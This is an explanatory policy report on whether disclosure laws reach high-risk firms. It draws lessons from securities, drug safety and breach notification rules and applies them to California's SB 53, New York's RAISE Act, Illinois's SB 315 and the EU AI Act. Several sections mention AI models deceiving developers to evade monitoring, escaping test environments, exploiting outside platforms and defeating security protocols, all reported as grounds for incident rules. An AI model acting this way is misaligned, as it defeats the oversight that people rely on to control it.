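# Do disclosure rules for AI reach the developers who matter most? Evidence from securities, drug safety and data breach law

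## What disclosure rules do and how firms escape them

A disclosure rule is a law that requires a firm to report facts about itself or its products but does not set standards for either. Companies with publicly traded shares must publish their accounts. Drug manufacturers must pass on reports of patients who fell ill after taking a medicine. A business that loses customers' personal data to a hacker must notify those customers.

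Governments can also act on conduct directly. A standard fixes what a firm must do or achieve, such as a ceiling on the lead in household paint, and officials punish firms that miss it. A licence requirement bans an activity until an official approves it. For example, no company may market a new prescription drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Lawmakers must know what safe conduct looks like to write a standard, and a licensing system needs officials who can recognise it. A disclosure rule requires much less knowledge in advance, which is a large part of its appeal for a technology that changes every few months. California, New York and Illinois have all imposed reporting duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of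 California's governor, favoured a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems while outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers help to check it.

Disclosures need checking because they come from the party with the most to lose from the facts. Whether a disclosure rule lowers risk depends on whether it reaches the highest-risk actors, meaning the firms or people, compliant or not, who account for most of the expected harm. AI reporting laws are too new to show whether they reach these actors. Three older regimes have longer records: Congress first required regular filings from listed companies in 1934, the FDA's present reporting rule for approved drugs dates from 1985, and breach notification began in California in 2003.

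### How reporting can reduce harm

The most obvious benefit of disclosure rules is that they give regulators information they can act on. A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000 may show up only after hundreds of thousands have taken it. If reports of those cases reach the FDA, it can require a new warning on the label or take the drug off the market. This works only if the agency has the staff to read the reports and the power to act on them.

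People can act on a disclosure without help from an official. Investors can sell their shares, patients can ask for a different prescription, and customers can freeze their credit files before a thief borrows in their names. These responses depend heavily on timing and attention. A warning about stolen data does little good a year after the theft, and people throw away many notices unread.

Disclosure rules also make lying easier to punish. A firm with no duty to speak often commits no offence by keeping quiet about a problem. Once the law requires a statement signed by an executive, prosecutors need to prove only that the statement was false and that the signer knew it, which can be much simpler than proving that the underlying conduct was illegal.

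Other firms avoid disclosure by fixing the problem they would otherwise have to report. California's breach law requires notice when unencrypted data is stolen, but when the data is encrypted, it requires notice only if the thief probably has the key as well. A company that wants to avoid sending notices can therefore encrypt its files, so the law can improve security even if nobody reads the notices.

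Regulators and users can act only on reports that arrive and are roughly true. Fear of punishment and the wish to avoid an embarrassing admission influence a firm only if it believes the facts will come out anyway. The effect of disclosure rules therefore depends heavily on whether there is a second reporter, someone other than the firm who learns the facts and can report them, such as a doctor, a victim, an employee or a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). The three older regimes differ more on whether such a reporter exists than on almost anything else.

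### Securities filings

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies with many outside investors to report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must register if it lists securities on a US exchange. It must also register if it has more than $10 million in assets and one class of shares with either at least 2,000 registered holders or at least 500 who are not "accredited" investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones). A company that offers securities to the public must also report.

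A covered company files an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the financial information in both. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts, but the quarterly figures are unaudited, according to Securities Lawyer 101, a legal information site. The company must also file a Form 8-K when certain events occur, often within four business days. According to the SEC, these events include the completion of an acquisition, a change of auditor, and the departure of a director or principal officer.

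A reporting trigger is the event or finding that starts a duty to report. For the 10-K and 10-Q, the trigger is the calendar, and every filing becomes public at once in the SEC's online database, EDGAR, so anyone can see when one is missing. The trigger for an 8-K is an event, so outsiders can't distinguish a company that conceals an event from one where nothing happened. Most reporting duties in drug safety and breach law have the same problem.

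In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports with a single six-month report on a new Form 10-S, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The change was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the SEC for overstating its benefits and understating its harms.

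Of the three fields, securities law has the most people besides the firm itself who can report a problem. The auditor sees the books and, if the board fails to deal with a serious illegal act, must ultimately make sure the SEC is told. An employee who tips off the SEC can collect 10% to 30% of the money it recovers when the sanctions exceed $1 million. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a financial reason to investigate firms and publish what they find.

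If a company stops filing, the SEC may suspend trading in its shares for up to 10 business days and may revoke their registration, according to the exam guide CertFuel. The penalties for lying are heavier. A person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a filing faces up to 20 years in prison, and shareholders who lost money can sue. The lighter penalties for not filing make sense for a company that needs public investors, because losing access to them would nearly ruin it. They do much less harm to a company that can raise money privately.

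### Drug side effects

An adverse event is a harmful occurrence after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The definition is deliberately broad. If companies had to report only the harms their drugs caused, each would first have to decide whether its own product was to blame, and would not report until that was settled.

The rule for approved drugs, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), puts the main duty on the company that holds the approval. The company must review every adverse event it hears of, from any source in any country. If an event is serious and unexpected, the company must send the FDA an "Alert report" within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious events are death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, along with some events that might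 lead to one of these without treatment. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it or lists only a milder form. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected. Companies put other events in periodic reports, which they file quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

Several provisions make it easier for companies to report adverse events, or harder to avoid learning of them. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company can still deny that it did. Companies must keep records of all known adverse events for 10 years. They must also have written surveillance procedures. A firm therefore cannot lawfully organise itself so that complaints never reach anyone who would have to act on them. An archived FDA inspection programme directs investigators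 who find serious deficiencies to obtain copies of these procedures and look into the staff's qualifications.

However, when an adverse event turns up in a study after the drug is on sale, the company must file an Alert report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. There may be a decent reason for this exception, since seriously ill patients in a long study will have many health problems unrelated to the treatment. But it returns the judgement of causation to the firm in the setting where the best evidence is likely to appear.

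Doctors and patients can voluntarily report to the FDA through the MedWatch programme, and their reports join the manufacturers' in a database that the agency has long run under the name FAERS. The eCFR text shows that the FDA also forwards some reports to the manufacturer, which must then follow them up. A company that withholds a complaint therefore can't be sure that the agency hasn't already heard from the patient's doctor. But the doctor or patient has to suspect the drug first, and someone who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller may well blame age or diet.

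The FDA may withdraw a drug's approval, and so end its sales, if the company fails to keep the required records and make the required reports. This severe threat is possible only because the company needs a license to sell the drug. Breach notification duties, like most reporting duties outside closely regulated industries, are not tied to a license that the government can revoke.

### Data breaches

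In April 2002 a hacker broke into California's payroll computers, which held the names, salaries and Social Security numbers of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reported that about two months passed before the employees learned of it. That September the governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), the first breach notification statute, which took effect on July 1, 2003. Other states copied it, and South Dakota and Alabama were the last of the 50 to pass such a law, in 2018, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

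Under the current Californian text, published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, a business must notify any resident whose unencrypted personal information an unauthorised person has acquired, or probably has. It has 30 days from discovering the breach or learning of it from someone else, with extra time if police ask for it or if the business needs it to establish the extent of the breach and secure its systems. If the notice goes to more than 500 residents, the business must also send a sample copy to the state's Attorney General within a further 15 days. The Attorney General publishes these samples. The notices are therefore mainly for the victims and secondarily for the state.

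Before the new 30-day limit, the law required notice "without unreasonable delay", which left businesses to decide what was reasonable. *SB 446* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that introduced the limit, found that firms had reported many breaches more than a year after the first unauthorized access to the data. Part of that delay probably reflects slow detection, which the limit doesn't shorten because the 30 days begin only when the business discovers the breach.

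The European Union reversed this order, putting the regulator before the victims. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the organisation in charge of the data to notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and to give reasons if it takes longer. A separate article requires notice to the victims where the risk to them is high. An organisation need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, but it must document every breach so that the authority can check its decisions. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, reads the law as putting the burden of proof on the organisation: if it does not notify, it must be able to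 show that there was no risk.

This regime may loosen too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification only for breaches likely to pose a high risk, and allowing 96 hours for it, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported both changes. Member governments settled their negotiating position, which also includes 96 hours, on October 21, 2026, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until it agrees its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported, so 72 hours remains the law for now. The extra day seems minor. The higher threshold matters more because the organisation that suffered the breach also assesses its risk, and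 would no longer have to report any breach it rated below "high".

Second reporters are scarcer for data breaches than in drug safety. A patient knows which pill she took, but a victim of identity theft usually doesn't know which company lost her details. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* warns that the organisation that sent a notice is not always the one that had the breach. Banks can sometimes work out the source by noticing that a batch of defrauded cards were all used at the same shop. The hackers also know which company they breached, and extortion gangs often publish the stolen data when it refuses to pay.

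In California, customers harmed by a late or missing data breach notice can sue for damages, but they first have to find out about the breach. In the EU, authorities can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to give notice of a breach.

### Four ways to escape

A firm can avoid a disclosure rule by being an out-of-scope actor, one the rule does not cover because of its size, location, legal form or a technical threshold. Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million from investors on false claims about its technology, never listed its shares and so never had to file audited annual accounts with the SEC. The thresholds in securities law count assets and shareholders, which are at best rough measures of the damage a company could do, and the SEC lets firms exclude employees who received shares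 as pay. Bommasani and colleagues concede the same weakness in AI policy, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

A firm covered by a disclosure rule can withhold a report it owes. The HIPAA Journal, which covers medical privacy, described several ransomware attacks that Californian healthcare facilities never reported to the state's Department of Justice, although the hackers had probably obtained patients' data.

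A firm can also report falsely, or so vaguely that the report is useless. Before it collapsed in 2001, the energy trader Enron filed annual accounts with its auditor's approval while using affiliated partnerships to keep large debts off its balance sheet. Vagueness is safer for the firm, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

The last way for firms to escape disclosure is to avoid looking for what they would have to report. Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, sent sensitive health information on 4.7 million members to Google for three years without noticing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Until it noticed, it had no breach to disclose. The committee blames negligence, and nothing in its account suggests that the insurer deliberately avoided finding out, but the two look much the same from outside. When the duty to disclose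 begins at discovery, a firm benefits from poor monitoring whether or not it is deliberate.

A bigger fine, the usual remedy, works on only two of these, silence and false reports. Both are violations, and a stiffer penalty can deter them if there is some chance of getting caught. A firm outside the scope breaks no rule, so only a change in scope can reach it. A firm that has not looked for problems usually breaks no rule either, and a higher fine for failing to report may even discourage it from looking, since it would face a larger penalty if it found something and didn't report it. A separate duty to look helps here, like the audit in securities law or the FDA's requirement for written surveillance procedures.

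### Why a count of compliant firms can mislead

Regulators tend to describe the success of a reporting law by the number of reports received or the percentage of covered firms that file on time. These figures are easy to collect but leave out most of what matters. The percentage excludes firms that the rule does not cover. False reports count the same as true ones, and a firm that endangers a hundred people counts the same as one that endangers ten million. Even a rise in breach notices is ambiguous, since it may come from more breaches or from more honest reporting.

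A better measure is the share of risk covered: the share of total expected harm that lies with actors who report truthfully, as opposed to the share of firms that comply. As a fraction, it is

share of risk covered = expected harm from actors who report truthfully ÷ expected harm from all actors

where "all actors" includes those outside the rule's scope, and expected harm means the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size. If one firm in ten carries nine-tenths of the danger and that firm alone stays silent, 90% of firms comply and the share of risk covered is 10%.

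Breach notices in California suggest how much larger a few cases can be than the rest. By June 2025, the Attorney General had received more than 240 notices that year, each for a breach affecting over 500 residents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Blue Shield's leak alone affected 4.7 million people, as many as 240 other breaches averaging nearly 20,000 people each. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a payments processor, came to light in February 2024 and affected more than 100 million people nationwide, about twenty times as many as Blue Shield's leak. The number of people affected is a crude proxy for harm, since a leaked email password is far less serious than a leaked medical history. But if harm follows a similar pattern, the state could receive honest notices for 239 of 240 breaches and still miss most of the damage.

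The share of risk covered cannot be calculated from a register alone. The numerator requires knowing which reports are true, and the denominator requires an estimate of the harm that silent firms and out-of-scope actors might cause. Estimating the share therefore requires evidence from outside the firms' own filings, including audits, hospital records, court cases and other records from second reporters. A high share also does not mean that the harm has stopped, since a firm can report a danger accurately without ending it.

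## What AI developers must report by law

Five statutes contain most of the reporting duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to the companies that build the most capable models. California's AB 2013 deals with training data, and the European Union's AI Act covers both the most capable models and training data. On December 5, 2026, only the California and EU laws were in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois phases in its main duties over 2027 and 2028.

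### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold may become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill passed, warned that a dangerous model may need less computing power as training grows more efficient.

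Nearly every duty in the act concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

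Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A smaller company's report need only include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

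Large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics for it, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous and how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The state sets no standard that a framework must meet, but a company that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. This makes its promises enforceable and gives its lawyers a reason to promise less.

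Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, before or without releasing them. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The committee thought this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The duty is weak because it covers only assessments a company has made, so a company that assesses less has less to report, unless its framework commits it to assessing these risks.

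A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the act requires, makes a materially false statement or fails to follow its own framework. For any large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

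Earlier versions of the bill had tougher provisions that were removed to satisfy opponents. The committee's analysis lists them: independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation, and whistleblower protection for contractors. These were the parts of the bill most likely to matter to a company that wanted to hide something, though they had little to do with companies that already publish their safety work.

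### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois adopted the same definition:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
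- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every category except deception requires that harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until the theft hurt someone. Even then, it would have to connect the injury to a theft that might have happened a year earlier on another continent.

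The category for materialised catastrophic risk seems to have the highest threshold. On its natural reading, it covers only harm on the statutory scale, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The wording could arguably be read more loosely to include smaller harm from the same kind of event. On the stricter reading, the disaster would already be in the news by the time a developer reported it, although the report could still help officials identify the cause.

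Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, which rules out most of what has worried officials. The governor's office says that in dozens of recent incidents AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If a model did this and stole a database, that alone would not be reportable unless the model also deceived its developer.

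Deception is the only category in which a near miss can be reportable. An incident could qualify if a model hides its activity from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, and perhaps also if it does so during a test of an unrelated skill. But deception has to be reported only if the developer notices it, which is inherently difficult, and concludes that it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

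Under the FDA's rule for approved drugs, companies mostly report adverse events without first deciding whether the drug caused them, whereas SB 53 leaves the developer to judge causation before it reports. An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents, but the September 2025 amendments limited several categories to incidents that result in harm. The narrower definition reduces the number of trivial reports the state receives, but it also makes a year without reports even weaker evidence of safety.

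### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shares California's thresholds, frameworks and transparency reports, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has. A company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company more room to argue about when the deadline started.

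New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Unlike SB 53, the act requires large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and its contacts. The penalty for failing to file is a modest $1,000 a day, and the act includes no power to refuse a filing. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, must publish the list of companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which companies are missing.

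Illinois went furthest when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making it the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopts New York's registration scheme, penalties and 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief. Registration starts on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

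### Training data and the European rules

AB 2013, which California enacted in 2024, reaches far more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and their rough quantity, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The requirement starts on January 1, 2026 and applies before each later release or substantial modification of a generative AI system, according to the legislative digest in State of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). AB 2013 does not assign an official to receive the summaries and sets no penalty of its own. The developer xAI sued to block the law.

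The summaries may help an author who suspects that a company copied her books. They are much less useful to someone worried about weapons or AI systems that escape human control, because nobody can infer a model's abilities from a list of its datasets.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, and give information to companies that build products on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content using an official template. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

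The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Assembly committee noted that European regulators can also use other measures, such as the number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

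A single death can count as a serious incident in Europe, and so can serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of incident. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

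| Law | Scope | Trigger | Recipient | Publicity | Verification | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Release of a model; quarterly for internal use; critical safety incident (15 days) | Cal OES; company's website | Frameworks and transparency reports public; incident reports confidential | No audit | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
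| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | As in SB 53, for models in New York | As in SB 53, but 72 hours for incidents; registration every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services; company's website | As in SB 53, plus a public list of registered developers | No audit; the office can write further reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| SB 315, Illinois (2027–2028) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but 72 hours for incidents; yearly registration | State emergency agency; Attorney General; company's website | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
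| AB 2013, California (in force) | Generative AI offered to Californians; no size threshold | Release or substantial modification | Company's website | Fully public | None | None of its own |
| AI Act, EU (in force) | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Market release; reaching the threshold (two weeks); serious incident | AI Office; national authorities; companies building on the model | Training summary public; the rest mostly confidential | AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

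### Who can check a report

In California, almost nobody can check a report before a lawsuit. Cal OES must review the reports that developers submit and may review those from the public, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company's records or question its staff. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the reason for a redaction, where they can do so without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could obtain the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

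The public can't check much either. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. An outsider who knew of an incident would struggle to tell from such a report whether the developer had disclosed it.

Anyone can report an incident through the portal that Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal is useful to victims and security researchers who find an AI agent in their own systems, but much less useful for incidents involving a model that a company uses only in-house.

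The Illinois audit is the most serious attempt by a state to close this gap. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. It then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

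However, the audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor has no direct instruction to look for incidents that the company failed to report. The auditor may still find some, because it checks whether the company follows its framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. How much this check finds will depend on how specific the company makes its framework.

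European officials have the strongest powers on paper. The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model using the developer's programming interface or source code.

### Which employees the law protects

Apart from an AI company itself, its staff are the most likely to report an incident, because many incidents leave no victim who would notice. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The term covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes members of a safety team, but probably not a training engineer who stumbles on a problem or a salesperson who hears of one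 from a customer.

People outside the definition keep some protection because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees who report violations of law. That statute may not cover reports of dangers that break no rule, and there are many of these because SB 53 sets few standards. For example, an engineer would be protected for reporting an unfiled incident but might not be for reporting a frightening, lawful experiment. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

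SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem, but not disclosures to the press. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

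The whistleblower chapter in California's *Labor Code section 1107* has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, and it covers models below the computing threshold. This definition helps decide whose job is protected, but it does not oblige the company to report such a theft.

Illinois copied the definition of a covered employee and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients, but left out the rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so whistleblowers in New York must rely on general employment law. The EU applies its whistleblower directive, which protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. None of these laws offers whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the SEC does. Even if they did, a 10% award on a $1 million fine would be small compared with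 what a senior AI researcher risks by losing her job.

### Trust but verify, and the case against state rules

The "trust but verify" approach of Bommasani and colleagues is meant to produce evidence before lawmakers set standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers may entrench the wrong practice if they set a rule too early and may leave society unprotected if they wait too long. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

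This plan is sensible as long as it includes both trust and verification, but California's statute provides for trust much more fully than for verification. Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. One contributor to their report has since joined a developer, Anthropic, and another has joined a state agency, Cal OES.

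Critics' first objection to state rules is that there are so many of them. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of laws that developers must follow. So far, the added reporting burden looks fairly light. The three states define a frontier model and a critical safety incident in the same way, so one investigation can serve all three, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will generally meet the 15-day one. Each law also allows a federal reporting scheme to replace its own if officials find the federal one at least as strict. The Illinois audit adds a real cost, but only for companies with revenue over $500 million.

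A second objection is that if three states can set terms for an industry that sells worldwide, voters elsewhere have no say. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Trump administration that wants the United States to win the AI race, particularly against China, and treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle. The objection about voters is stronger against safety standards, which could conflict from state to state, than against a duty to report.

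The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandated transparency over prescriptive rules as a starting point. The free-market R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* criticises a different measure, Newsom's March 2026 order on state purchasing of AI, for applying strict standards without the analytical basis he had once demanded.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 is also aimed only at the largest models.

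### Changes under way in December 2026

By September 2026 Newsom's position had changed considerably since his veto. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had rejected, including a "kill switch". That month he also signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

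On November 18 the state published recommendations from the process that the order began. The governor's office says in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

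These recommendations would turn a disclosure rule into something closer to drug regulation and would cover companies that SB 53 leaves out. The legislature has not yet acted on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The industry groups that fought SB 53 in 2025 will presumably oppose new legislation too, and they won most of the amendments they sought last time.

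In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. Newsom's office criticized it in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an act of Congress is the larger threat to the state laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

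Bills in Congress differ widely. One that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a federal evaluation programme. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would need strong evidence to show this, and the developer would hold much of it.

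The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, responded to the criticism by calling that wording "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. If Congress overrode the state reporting duties without replacing them, the United States would lose its only statutory incident reports on frontier models before California had published its first annual summary.

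## When it pays a firm to report

A developer knows far more about its models than any official does, and it decides whether to pass on bad news. Economists have modelled this decision since the early 1980s, at first for sellers with no duty to disclose. Their early result was that, under certain conditions, a seller reveals even bad news because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. Much of the later work explains why real firms still withhold it.

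### Why buyers distrust silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may state the exact number, promise "at least" some number or leave the box unlabelled, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they treat an unlabelled box as empty. Every seller therefore does best by stating the full count, even a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

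Suppose that many AI companies have each tested the safety of their model, and that the results make the companies worth between $0 and $100 million to investors, with every value equally common. At first only companies worth more than $80 million publish their results. The others are worth $40 million on average, so investors pay $40 million for any company that publishes nothing. A company worth $60 million now loses $20 million by keeping quiet, so it publishes, as does every other company worth more than $40 million. The companies still silent are worth $20 million on average, so those worth more than that publish too, and the average falls to $10 million. This continues until every company except the very worst has published. Economists call this unravelling. Smith teaches it at Stanford, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, using the example of students who decide whether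 to reveal their grades.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer. The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. That buyer knows how many facts exist and can guess how bad the rest are, but readers of a developer's transparency report generally don't know how many tests the developer ran.

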